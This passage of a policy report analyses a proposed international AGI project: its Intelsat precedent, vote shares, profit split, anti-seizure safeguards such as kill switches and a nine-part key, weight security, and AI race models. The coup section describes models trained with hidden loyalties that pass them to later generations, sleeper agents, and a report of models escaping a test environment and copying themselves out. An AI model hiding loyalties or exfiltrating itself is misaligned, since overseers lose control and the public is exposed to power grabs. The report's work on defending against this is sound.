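In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement within a few years. That agreement took effect in February 1973 and considerably reduced its power. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971), no governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes those in favor held. On a board of about twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States. A separate assembly,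 in which every state had one vote, considered general policy and long-term aims.

MacAskill likes this history because the United States shared control of a technology that mattered both commercially and strategically. The interim agreement came only two years after COMSAT was founded, and the network covered the whole world by 1969. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, before regional systems and fibre-optic cables became serious competitors. Its members privatised it in 2001.

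The comparison is weakest on timing. In 1964 all the parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and expect to bargain from a better position later. An American lead in AGI might grow. MacAskill's draft treaty nonetheless also starts with interim terms, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI has arrived by the time the permanent terms are negotiated, the United States might no longer need anything from its partners. The partners would be safer if the treaty cut the American share on fixed dates, or if the permanent terms took effect before AGI.

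Military secrecy was also easier for Intelsat to manage than it could be for an AGI project, because armed forces built their own classified satellites, while the commercial and military versions of AGI could be the same model. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems.

### The arithmetic of 52%

In his Forethought note, MacAskill divides the equity in four. The founders invest in proportion to their shares, and votes follow equity.

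| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers: countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority and major ones need two-thirds. The calculations that follow are this report's own, made from his percentages.

Suppose first that every share carries a vote. The United States, with 52%, then decides ordinary matters alone, and nothing can pass without it. For a two-thirds majority it needs another 14.7 points. The eight other founders have 15, so all nine together just reach it, with 67%. If even one medium-sized founder dissented, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group. The 67% includes Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands, so one reader of the LessWrong copy of Forethought's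 note was wrong to object that the Five Eyes would hold it by themselves and could run the world.

But company shares have no votes, and the note does not say whether they still count towards the total. If they drop out, the American share of the votes is

52 / (100 − c)

where c is the percentage of equity that companies and individuals hold. The United States reaches two-thirds by itself when c is 22, because 52/78 is exactly two-thirds.

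| Who holds the 23% | Votes counted | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies hold 10%, countries 13% | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies hold 22%, countries 1% | 78 | 66.7% |
| Companies hold all of it | 77 | 67.5% |

Companies would probably not buy quite that much, but the project could start in the same position because it would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes either, the United States would begin with 67.5% of the votes and keep a two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than 1% of all the shares.

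It is also uncertain whether the 10% for states in good standing carries votes. Votes are supposed to follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for these states. If their shares have no votes, the turning point falls from 22% to 12%, and the United States would have 77.6% of the votes if the only other voters were its fellow founders.

The remaining check is that major decisions also need consent from two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four could block it. This condition appears in the main text of the note, but the draft treaty's clause on major decisions requires only two-thirds of the votes. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so if governments adopted the draft as written, an American two-thirds majority could rewrite the rest of it.

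Intelsat's interim rule suggests another safeguard. In 1964 it required 12.5 votes from members other than the United States, about a third of the votes they held. MacAskill's two-thirds rule requires a similar proportion, 14.7 out of 48, if every share votes. But as fewer of the other shares vote, the United States needs less outside support, and eventually none. A rule requiring the United States plus a third of all other votes would still require outside support, whoever bought the equity.

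A smaller problem is that some founders might not get a seat on the board. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a governor, and MacAskill doesn't say how the eight founders would divide their 15%. An equal split would give each of them almost 1.9%, enough for a seat. But if they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and the Netherlands just under 1%. Neither would get a seat, even though Dutch lithography machines are a large part of the allies' bargaining power.

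### Other voting rules

Only about 20% of international organisations decided by weighted votes in the decades after the Second World War, while about 45% decided by majority and 35% by unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The overview is a rough note that took about twenty hours and relied partly on language models, so its details need checking before anyone drafts from them.

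CERN gives **each member state one vote**. Under that rule, five smaller countries in a joint project among MacAskill's founders could direct a system that the United States had mostly paid for. The United States would be unlikely to agree to that while it holds about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. According to Forethought's overview, it refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, because it could not get weighted votes. But the Clinton administration did sign the revised seabed agreement in 1994, and the Senate has never approved it. A joint project founded by treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

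**Double majorities.** According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the population, and at least four states must oppose a law to block it. The United States has about 45% of the nine founders' population, so the others could not reach 65% without it, but under the four-state rule it would still need three allies to block a decision. Population would be an odd basis for a project that depends on money and chips, and it would give India a dominant position if India joined. MacAskill's main text already contains a more suitable double majority, of votes and of founders.

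*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a plan for a halt that gives the United States and China vetoes. They would be the first members of an executive council whose proactive decisions need consensus. A technical body could act quickly, but either country could overturn its actions. Two rivals would probably not accept less. But vetoes favor the default, so either country could also stop the technical body from tightening a limit that better algorithms had made too loose.

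Large states will ask for something close to a veto even where the rules don't mention one, because a majority could otherwise write a rule that slowed only the chips one country uses, or that forced the leading developer to share its technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses how states might agree on rules built into AI chips, describes these risks but also notes that letting a supermajority overrule a single state limits concentrated power.

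The required majority matters as much as the distribution of votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) usually decides by a majority of votes but needs 85% for some important matters, and the United States is the only member with enough votes to block those alone. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's board of governors, warns negotiators not to focus on voting weights and neglect the threshold. In MacAskill's scheme, requiring 70% instead of two-thirds would stop the United States from deciding alone even if companies held the whole 23%, provided the states in good standing could vote.

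### Decisions that need a higher bar

The decisions MacAskill considers major include choosing the company that builds the system, limiting the values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and handing intellectual property to a private firm. He wants these limits on values to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

His list is good but omits starting a bigger training run and using a finished model inside the project before deployment. The organisation can also change the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold and approve training runs outside the project, apparently by ordinary vote. The United States could therefore raise the threshold, or exempt an American company from the ban on outside frontier training, without any other member's support.

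| Decision | In MacAskill's draft | A safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget, staff, choice of sites | Ordinary | Ordinary; delay costs more than a poor choice |
| Starting a much larger training run | Not listed | Two-thirds of votes and six founders |
| Using a new model for AI research inside the project | Not listed | The same |
| Changing the compute threshold or approving an outside run | Apparently ordinary | The same |
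| Deploying a model | Major | The same |
| Releasing weights; amending the treaty | Major | A still higher bar, perhaps seven or eight founders |
| Pausing a run or withdrawing a model | Not listed | Any three founders, for 30 days |

The table requires more support for decisions where a mistake would be harder to undo, so releasing weights needs more support than deploying a model. Pausing should need less support than starting, for the same reason that one member's finding of danger should take effect everywhere for a limited time. Three nervous founders could keep renewing a pause while China catches up, so a second pause on the same evidence should need a majority.

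According to Forethought's overview, existing organisations similarly apply their strictest decision-making rules mostly where money, security or amendments are at stake. Very strict rules can make organisations less effective. In a survey of about a thousand delegates cited in the overview, those whose organisations decided by consensus rated their organisations worse at solving problems.

### What would bring Washington in

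The United States shared control of Intelsat for its own political reasons, not because its allies forced it to. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, which a network imposed by one superpower would have spoiled. It also wanted to prevent AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. The United States had the technology and had already ordered the first satellite, and COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't, and settled for the best terms they could get.

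No equally strong motive exists for AGI today. Washington wants the world to run on American AI, but it is pursuing that through Pax Silica without giving anyone a vote. MacAskill therefore lists inducements and threats. The judgements below about their credibility are not his.

| Offer or threat | Credibility |
|---|---|
| Allies share the cost | Modest. American companies can raise very large sums themselves, though perhaps not the $1 trillion he expects a training run to cost by 2030 |
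| Foreign researchers, and Americans who would distrust a purely national project, agree to work on it | Fair, especially if the president is unpopular among researchers |
| The project gets first claim on chips and chipmaking machines | Good. Only the allies can promise the machines |
| Partners check one another's power | Real, but it appeals least to a president who would be the one checked |
| Allies withhold chips or lithography machines | Serious but slow. Installed machines keep working for a while, and the Dutch ones depend on American parts |
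| They sell to China instead | Poor. It would endanger the sellers too |
| They close their markets to American AI | Fair for the EU, if its hospitals and firms can manage without |
| They forbid their citizens to work on American projects | Poor. Courts might object, and engineers can change citizenship |
| They build a rival system | Poor for several years. The EU has about 5% of the world's AI compute |
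| They attack data centres | Not credible from an ally |

The best offer and the best threat both involve chipmaking equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments could promise the project years of priority for new equipment, which American companies would value, and could hint that deliveries might otherwise be delayed. They would have to do this before the United States had enough chips to build AGI without further deliveries, or a chip industry that no longer needed their equipment.

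The threats would carry more weight if leaders believed an intelligence explosion was near, and MacAskill believes Washington would also accept higher costs in that case. But sole control of AGI would then be worth more to Washington. If AI developed more slowly, sharing a trillion-dollar cost would matter more, and the threats would sound absurd. He thinks slower development is more likely, and he says in a footnote that he has grown more hesitant about the whole project, partly because he now expects a milder intelligence explosion.

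Perhaps his best remaining argument is that the United States would concede little. It would still make ordinary decisions, keep half the data centres and be able to veto anything, and it would gain a monopoly that it largely controlled. An administration worried about its successor might find that attractive. The allies should notice, however, that every loophole in the voting rules makes the deal more acceptable in Washington because it weakens the limits on the United States.

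### Who gets the money

Investors in MacAskill's project receive profits in proportion to what they put in. Countries can also contribute in kind, so Taiwan, for example, might get its shares at a discount in exchange for chip factories. The 10% for states in good standing appears to be free. Half of it is split equally among countries and half according to population.

Suppose the project earns a profit of $1 trillion a year, 180 countries with a combined 6 billion people are in good standing, and none of the countries in the table has bought extra shares.

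| Country | Share of profit | Amount a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | about $1,500 |
| India | 1.2% | $12 billion | about $8.50 |
| Nigeria | 0.23% | $2.3 billion | about $9.50 |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | $280 million | about $28,000 |

The American money is a return on an enormous investment, while the other countries paid nothing. Still, $9.50 would be poor compensation for a Nigerian who had lost their job to the AI system that earned it. The half divided equally among states mostly helps very small ones. Distributing nearly all of the 10% by population and need would be fairer, but it would give the governments of small states less reason to follow the rules.

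Access might be worth more to poor countries than dividends. States in good standing could cheaply buy restricted use of the project's models and trade in goods made with AI. Members would also commit not to use AI to violate these states' sovereignty, and would give them a "fair share" (undefined in the draft) of newly valuable resources. Higher dividends would make access more expensive, because a monopoly earns its profits by charging more. A Nigerian ministry that paid monopoly prices for AI could easily pay more than it received in dividends, so a price cap would probably do more good than another few percentage points of equity.

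Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. It also chose satellites that could serve countries with little telephone traffic, which AT&T's design would have neglected. Forethought's history gives two reasons why the rich members stopped supporting the organisation. The first is that when competition pushed prices down in rich countries, the equal rate gave poor countries the lower prices too. The second is that the United States lost its interest in winning over poor countries when the Cold War ended. Countries may therefore lose benefits that depend on a rivalry when that rivalry ends.

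Instead of running a joint project, governments could let foreigners buy shares in AI companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more corporations with shareholders from many countries develop AGI under government rules. This would need much less diplomacy. But a country that cannot afford shares would get nothing without a separate gift, and one reader of the proposal objected that early investors would keep most of the votes unless someone diluted their holdings.

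In either arrangement, a promised share of profit is worth little if the project can reinvest all its earnings and report no profit. Poor countries would do better with a small percentage of revenue, paid starting with the first sale. They also need protection against losing this income for political reasons. Under MacAskill's draft, two-thirds of the votes can decide that a country is no longer in good standing, and on some of the readings above, the United States alone has those votes. An independent panel should have to find that the country broke a rule before anyone stops the payments.

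## Keeping one government or leader from taking control

Voting rules restrain a government only while it chooses to obey them, so partner governments need protection that still works after a member has broken the treaty. Under MacAskill's Forethought plan, half of the joint project's computers would be in the United States. A president who ignored the other eight founders would have those computers, much of the staff and probably the newest model within reach.

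### Three routes to a seizure

Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and their reluctance has been an important check on would-be dictators. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could remove that check by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. The paper assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

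A host state could take over the data centres in its territory and shut its partners out. MacAskill worries that the United States might do this once the project had built AGI. The US government could do so without a coup at home, and Congress might approve, especially if war with China seemed close.

A leader of any member state could also turn the project's AI against their own country. Forethought describes a scenario in which armed forces hurriedly buy combat robots and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Part of the army could be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader whose opponents lacked comparable AI could also take control more slowly, without robots, by using AI to plan election campaigns, watch critics, find legal grounds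 to prosecute them, and eventually justify emergency powers.

The third danger comes from the company building the AI. A chief executive who had replaced most researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until an army bought a model that had it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would still be very difficult, because it required so much technical work by people. This obstacle shrinks as AI takes over the work. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, argues that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos also reduces the number of people a coup needs.

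### Spreading the machines

MacAskill would spread the other half of the computers among the remaining founders. If the United States seized its half, the allies could still run AI of similar strength on theirs with a copy of the weights. This would provide the counterweight Bengio wants in case one democracy fails.

Good security makes this harder. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose confining each group of computers that can read the weights to a single facility with a deliberately narrow connection. Any transfer too large for that connection would have to travel on encrypted disks. The team concedes that these limits may make training across distant sites infeasible. The project would probably have to train each model in one place and send finished copies elsewhere, so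 the country with the training site would always get the newest model first. The founders could put that site outside the United States, which already has the most votes, but the US government would dislike this and electricity would probably cost more.

### Kill switches

The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The plan does not specify what the switches would do or whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, a hacker who broke into the least careful founder's government could stop the whole project, and a founder could threaten to stop it during a trade dispute. If six founders had to act together, the host might already have control by the time they agreed.

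The host could also cut the cable that carries the command. A safer design would make the chips stop by default unless they received a fresh authorisation, for example every 30 days. The founders could then shut the project down by withholding the authorisation. Because Thiergart and colleagues want the network cut off from the outside world, officers from the founding countries might have to carry the authorisations in by hand. The host could still run the chips for up to 30 days, and it could tamper with them.

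MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. He offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy its own. This is much weaker, because if the allies destroyed the chips on their own soil, the United States would have the only working half. To destroy chips in Texas, the allies would have to get past the American authorities.

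### A key in nine parts

MacAskill would also encrypt the weights so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agreed. He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so it would be practical to encrypt them with one short key, K, and divide the key. The project would choose five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and calculate

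f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

using arithmetic modulo a large prime number. The first founder would receive f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values determine the whole formula and therefore K, which is f(0). Five values are compatible with every possible K, so five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about it.

Any six founders could collude to unlock the weights, and any four could block the rest. In MacAskill's group, the Five Eyes would need only one more country to unlock them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could prevent this only if all four refused. Requiring seven shares would let three founders block the rest, but then losing three shares in a fire or a war would make the weights permanently unreadable.

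The United States could veto any vote, but it could not block decryption alone, because the six-of-nine rule would let any six of the other eight members decrypt the model without it. Washington would probably demand a rule that required its share for decryption. The allies should resist this because, if the United States seized the running model, they could not decrypt their own copy under that rule.

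In practice the shares would not be fully independent. Most of the eight allies rely on the United States for their defence, so it might get five more shares by pressuring them. A leader who wanted to abuse the AI would also control their own country's share, unless that country divided it again. For instance, a government, a parliamentary committee and a court could each hold a part, with any two parts needed to use the share.

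### Once the weights are in use

A divided key protects a model in storage, such as one the project has paused or decided not to release. But the chips need the weights in readable form to train or run a model. The key would therefore not protect the newest model until it had been trained and encrypted, and the contractor's staff could keep a copy before then. If six founders unlocked a model on American soil, the host could also copy it, and the founders could not take that copy back.

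Confidential computing would partly close this gap. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the chip, and the chip first proves that it is running approved software. Anthropic has published design principles for serving models this way, and the founders could release their shares only to chips that passed the check. But according to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise that the chips will withstand physical attacks, and on Nvidia's Blackwell chips some of the protection depends on a separate processor. A host government would control the building and could probably order an American chipmaker to help it.

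The host could also use the model without copying the weights, by running it where it was already installed for as long as the authorisation lasted. It could also train another model, since many of the people who knew how would live there. If the original run took 90 days on all of the project's chips, repeating it on the American half would take about 180 days, or less if the government also took over private data centres. The switches and the divided key would therefore give the partners months at best.

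### Whom the AI obeys

MacAskill's draft treaty would bar the AI from being loyal to one country or person. Forethought proposes more specific rules, under which the AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around the project's security or insert a secret loyalty.

A rule that the AI must follow the law is harder to apply in a coalition than in one country. An order might be legal under US law but break the treaty, or the president and the courts might disagree about whether it was legal. It would help to list acts that the AI must refuse no matter who asks, such as disabling its own logs, hacking a member's armed forces or planning the use of force against a legislature. The list would miss some dangerous requests, because much of the work of seizing power looks like ordinary lobbying or legal research.

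Senior people can also get round the rules by using a version of the model without safeguards, or by retraining it. Forethought therefore wants security that holds even against chief executives, with different teams controlling different stages of development and several people reviewing all the code. The project would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. All nine governments could keep the fingerprint and check it against the running model. A match would show that nobody had tampered with the model since the fingerprint was taken, but the model might already have had a hidden loyalty by then.

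Auditors would have to look for a secret loyalty in the training data, the code and the record of changes to the code. They might fail if the company's AI was much better at hiding a loyalty than theirs was at finding one, so Forethought wants auditors to have access to AI that can do advanced AI research. It also recommends realistic exercises in which a team tries to insert a secret loyalty or obtain an unrestricted model. In a joint project, the partners should choose that team, because the contractor has an interest in passing the exercise.

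### Courts, legislatures and soldiers

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress oversee a purely American project through a board of technical experts, with binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to resolve objections as well as record them. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, the system that American agencies use for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

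A coalition could send such warnings to all nine governments at once, so the host could not withhold them. Forethought also proposes informing legislators from every major party. Both steps would make a quiet takeover harder, but they would also expose the project's secrets to more people.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections on the way to power, but replies that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This seems right about executives who could easily obtain secret access, but it is less reassuring about a president who already has a loyal majority in the legislature.

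One of Amodei's conditions for coalition members is that courts and legislatures oversee their autonomous weapons. A court or legal review panel might hold an off-switch, or the systems might be trained to seek out legitimate authority. The switch seems more dependable, because training could fail in a situation as unusual as a coup. For that reason, Forethought wants the switch hard-coded. Forethought would also divide command of autonomous weapons among officers, or require several people to approve large operations.

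Amodei's proposed ban on using these weapons at home, which he would extend to the police, would be fairly easy to monitor because people would notice armed robots in their streets. But by then it might be too late to enforce the ban. His proposed ban on government purchases of bulk personal data would be harder to monitor. It would also need to cover purchases by partner governments, since otherwise one member could ask another to buy and analyse data about the first member's citizens.

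Companies need limits too. Amodei notes that the East India Company acquired powers like those of a state, and he doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. A joint project could go further by owning the model weights and ensuring that its members can see all access by the contractor's executives.

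### Theft by outsiders

None of these checks can stop someone who steals a model's weights and runs the model elsewhere. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defined five levels of security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, basic staff training |
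| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few authorised people, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

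RAND judged in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2025, Anthropic still expected to need a higher standard of protection against theft by states than its current one, according to passages from its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to reach it.

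Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would defend against it with shielded buildings, guards, vetted staff who never work alone in the most sensitive areas, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the connection carried one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 185 days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The same defences would help against a model that tried to copy itself out, which has been a realistic concern since OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026.

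RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens. If each of nine founders insisted on access for just two people, that would already be 18 people, not counting the project's engineers.

Whether partners make theft easier depends largely on what they hold. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of breaking into each of the nine founders' sites, and the chances are independent. If every site held a readable copy of the weights, the chance of at least one theft would be about 37% a year. If each held only a share of the key, the attacker would need six shares, and the chance would be roughly one in a million. The real difference would be smaller because the founders might all buy the same faulty software, and because the weights must be readable wherever the model runs. Still, the founders should share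 control of the key more widely than readable weights.

RAND explains in a later report that research methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. No cryptographic method can split what a visiting scientist remembers into shares held by different partners. Each partner whose researchers join the core team adds to the risk that these methods leak, while a partner that sends only inspectors and holders of key shares adds much less.

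### Does a coalition restrain its members?

MacAskill argues that members will insist on checks and that few democratic leaders want to be autocrats. This is a good reason to trust the coalition's votes, which no single would-be autocrat outside the United States could win. It offers little reassurance about a seizure of control, because that would depend on the leader of the country where the computers are, who may be one of the few who do want to be autocrats.

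Forethought argues against a single project because it would remove the outsiders best able to catch an abuse. If one project is far ahead, nobody else has AI good enough to check its models for secret loyalties. Armies would also have no independent developers to buy from as a way of protecting themselves. Bengio similarly warned in 2023 that limiting dangerous AI to a few laboratories would give excessive power to whoever controlled them. Forethought accepts that centralisation could reduce racing and improve security, but would avoid it unless other risks made it necessary.

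Forethought suggests agreements between countries as one way to divide authority, citing the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But the Americans had the factories and could manage without Britain. In 1946 Congress, which had not known of the agreement, ended most nuclear cooperation, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

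A coalition can probably restrain abuses that are slow and visible, such as a proposal to loosen the rules on surveillance. It will struggle to stop a sudden seizure of control or an AI with a secret loyalty, and putting all the work in one project makes both more rewarding. If governments still choose a single project, they should hire at least two contractors with separate staff and comparable models, and have each examine the other's work. This would cost more and give thieves another target. Governments that do not expect an intelligence explosion have less reason to accept the risks of a single project, since they could regulate several competing companies instead.

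### How to tell that a safeguard has failed

| Safeguard | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|
| Spread of data centres | One site has newer models than the partners know about, or the host sends foreign staff home |
| Kill switches | The host keeps postponing drills, or chips go on running after their authorisation expires |
| Divided key | A stored model runs without six recorded approvals, or a founder cannot produce its share |
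| Rules on whom the AI serves | A fingerprint changes without an approved update, or an executive has a model that nobody monitors |
| Legislative and judicial oversight | Only the governing party gets briefings, or board members lose their jobs after refusing approval |
| Limits on weapons and surveillance | A government claims an emergency exception, or buys personal data through an ally |
| Protection against theft | The project's own testers get the weights out and nobody notices |

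Theft of the weights may leave no visible sign. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a year without a reported breach is poor evidence that the weights are safe. Regular tests would be better evidence, provided that the host could not waive the consequences of failure. For example, the founders could agree that if a kill-switch drill fails, no new training run may start until the switch passes another drill with officers from several countries present. Hastings-Woodhouse wants response plans for stolen weights and internal power grabs ready in advance.

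## Working out what would make a rival state hold back

China may keep training more capable models however well a coalition governs itself. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. The last step is a claim about what the Chinese government wants and believes, yet Thompson has met many people in the AI industry who rely on it just after saying they aren't experts on China.

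Game theory can show what a government would have to believe for holding back to make sense. Chinese speeches, Party journals and company statements give some evidence of whether the people in charge believe it.

### Why rivals cut corners

Much of the formal work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

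The model's remaining parameter is "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds losing. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, a team values its own win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It gains from doing so if s − Δ, roughly its chance of a safe win, is greater than s(1 − e), the value it puts on the leader's win. To hold the follower off, the leader has to keep its own safety level down to

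s = Δ/e

unless Δ is at least as large as e, in which case it can take full precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would double the safety level, and so would doubling the lead. This supports the argument that a democratic lead could pay for caution, but it supports reducing hostility just as much.

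Armstrong and his co-authors also varied what the teams know. In one version no team knows any team's capability, in another each team knows only its own, and in the last every team knows the capability of all the teams. They found that giving teams more information can increase the danger. The table shows this report's own calculation for two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1.

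| Enmity | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 59% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 67% |

If a team doesn't know where it stands in the race, cutting safety would improve its chance of winning only modestly. Once two teams learn that they are nearly level, a tiny cut in safety is enough to decide the race, so each undercuts the other. A team that learns it is far ahead can be careful with little risk of losing, but on average this does not make up for the added danger in close races.

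This result weakens the case for openness between rivals. It suggests that inspectors should confirm that a laboratory is keeping to a limit without publishing how close it is to the next breakthrough. But the teams in the model cannot agree to stop, so the result does not apply to information about whether the other side is complying, which is what an agreement needs most.

Later work changes some of these assumptions. The windfall paper adds a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profit, which should make losing the race less painful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors, returns to the question of what rivals know. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel and Lauwaert argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also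 argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains more concretely why racing is dangerous. A developer is safe while its systems' capabilities stay within the range it knows how to handle, and safety research extends that range. Racing leaves less time for this research at each level of capability. It also makes testing less useful, because discovering that the next step is unsafe helps little if the developer cannot risk stopping.

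### When mutual restraint holds

In an example made up for this report, two equally matched states each choose whether to race or hold back, which here means developing AI slowly under an agreement. Even if both hold back, one of them still builds highly capable AI first, and so wins. As before, winning is worth 1, a rival's win 1 − e, and disaster 0. Disaster has probability d if either state races and a lower probability, d′, if both hold back. If there is no disaster, each state has an even chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a state that races alone always wins.

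| The state's choice | Value to it if the rival holds back | Value to it if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | (1 − d′)(1 − e/2) | (1 − d)(1 − e) |
| Race | 1 − d | (1 − d)(1 − e/2) |

Mutual restraint is stable if neither state gains by breaking it alone:

(1 − d′)(1 − e/2) ≥ 1 − d

| Danger if anyone races (d) | Danger if both hold back (d′) | Enmity (e) | Value of mutual restraint | Value of racing alone | Is restraint stable? |
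|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.70 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.90 | No |

Mutual racing is also always stable, because a state that stops alone lets its rival win without reducing the danger. So even when both governments would prefer mutual restraint, each may race because it expects the other to.

With the first row's numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 70% chance that its rival will. If it believed that racing carried a 50% risk of disaster, a 28% chance would be enough. Fear of disaster can therefore partly replace trust in the rival. It can even make restraint stable between completely hostile states (e = 1), once d exceeds about 0.53.

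These probabilities are beliefs, and the two governments may disagree about them. If both put e at 0.4, but the coalition puts d at 0.3 and China puts it at 0.1, the coalition would keep an agreement and China would break it. The coalition therefore has to find out how worried the Chinese leadership is, and about what. It would learn little about this from asking whether its own scientists find the danger convincing.

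China is also behind, which makes restraint harder to accept if it preserves the gap. If China expects to win only a fifth of the time when both sides hold back, and the other numbers from the first row stay the same, restraint is worth 0.65 to China, less than the 0.70 from racing alone. If a believable promise to share the benefits raised the value of losing from 0.60 to 0.75, restraint would be worth 0.76 and China would have a reason to comply.

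The assumption that a lone racer always wins is pessimistic. Cheating is less attractive if the other side notices in time and restarts its own programme. In the table's second row, restraint becomes stable if early detection cuts the cheater's chance of winning to 75%, and in the third row, to about 60%. Hostile states that are not very worried about AI could therefore still keep an agreement if each could catch the other's cheating early.

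The example treats each state as one decision-maker, although a Chinese or American company might race without its government's approval. It also leaves out war and later rounds of bargaining. It is useful mainly for showing what to look for in the evidence.

### How worried the Chinese leadership is

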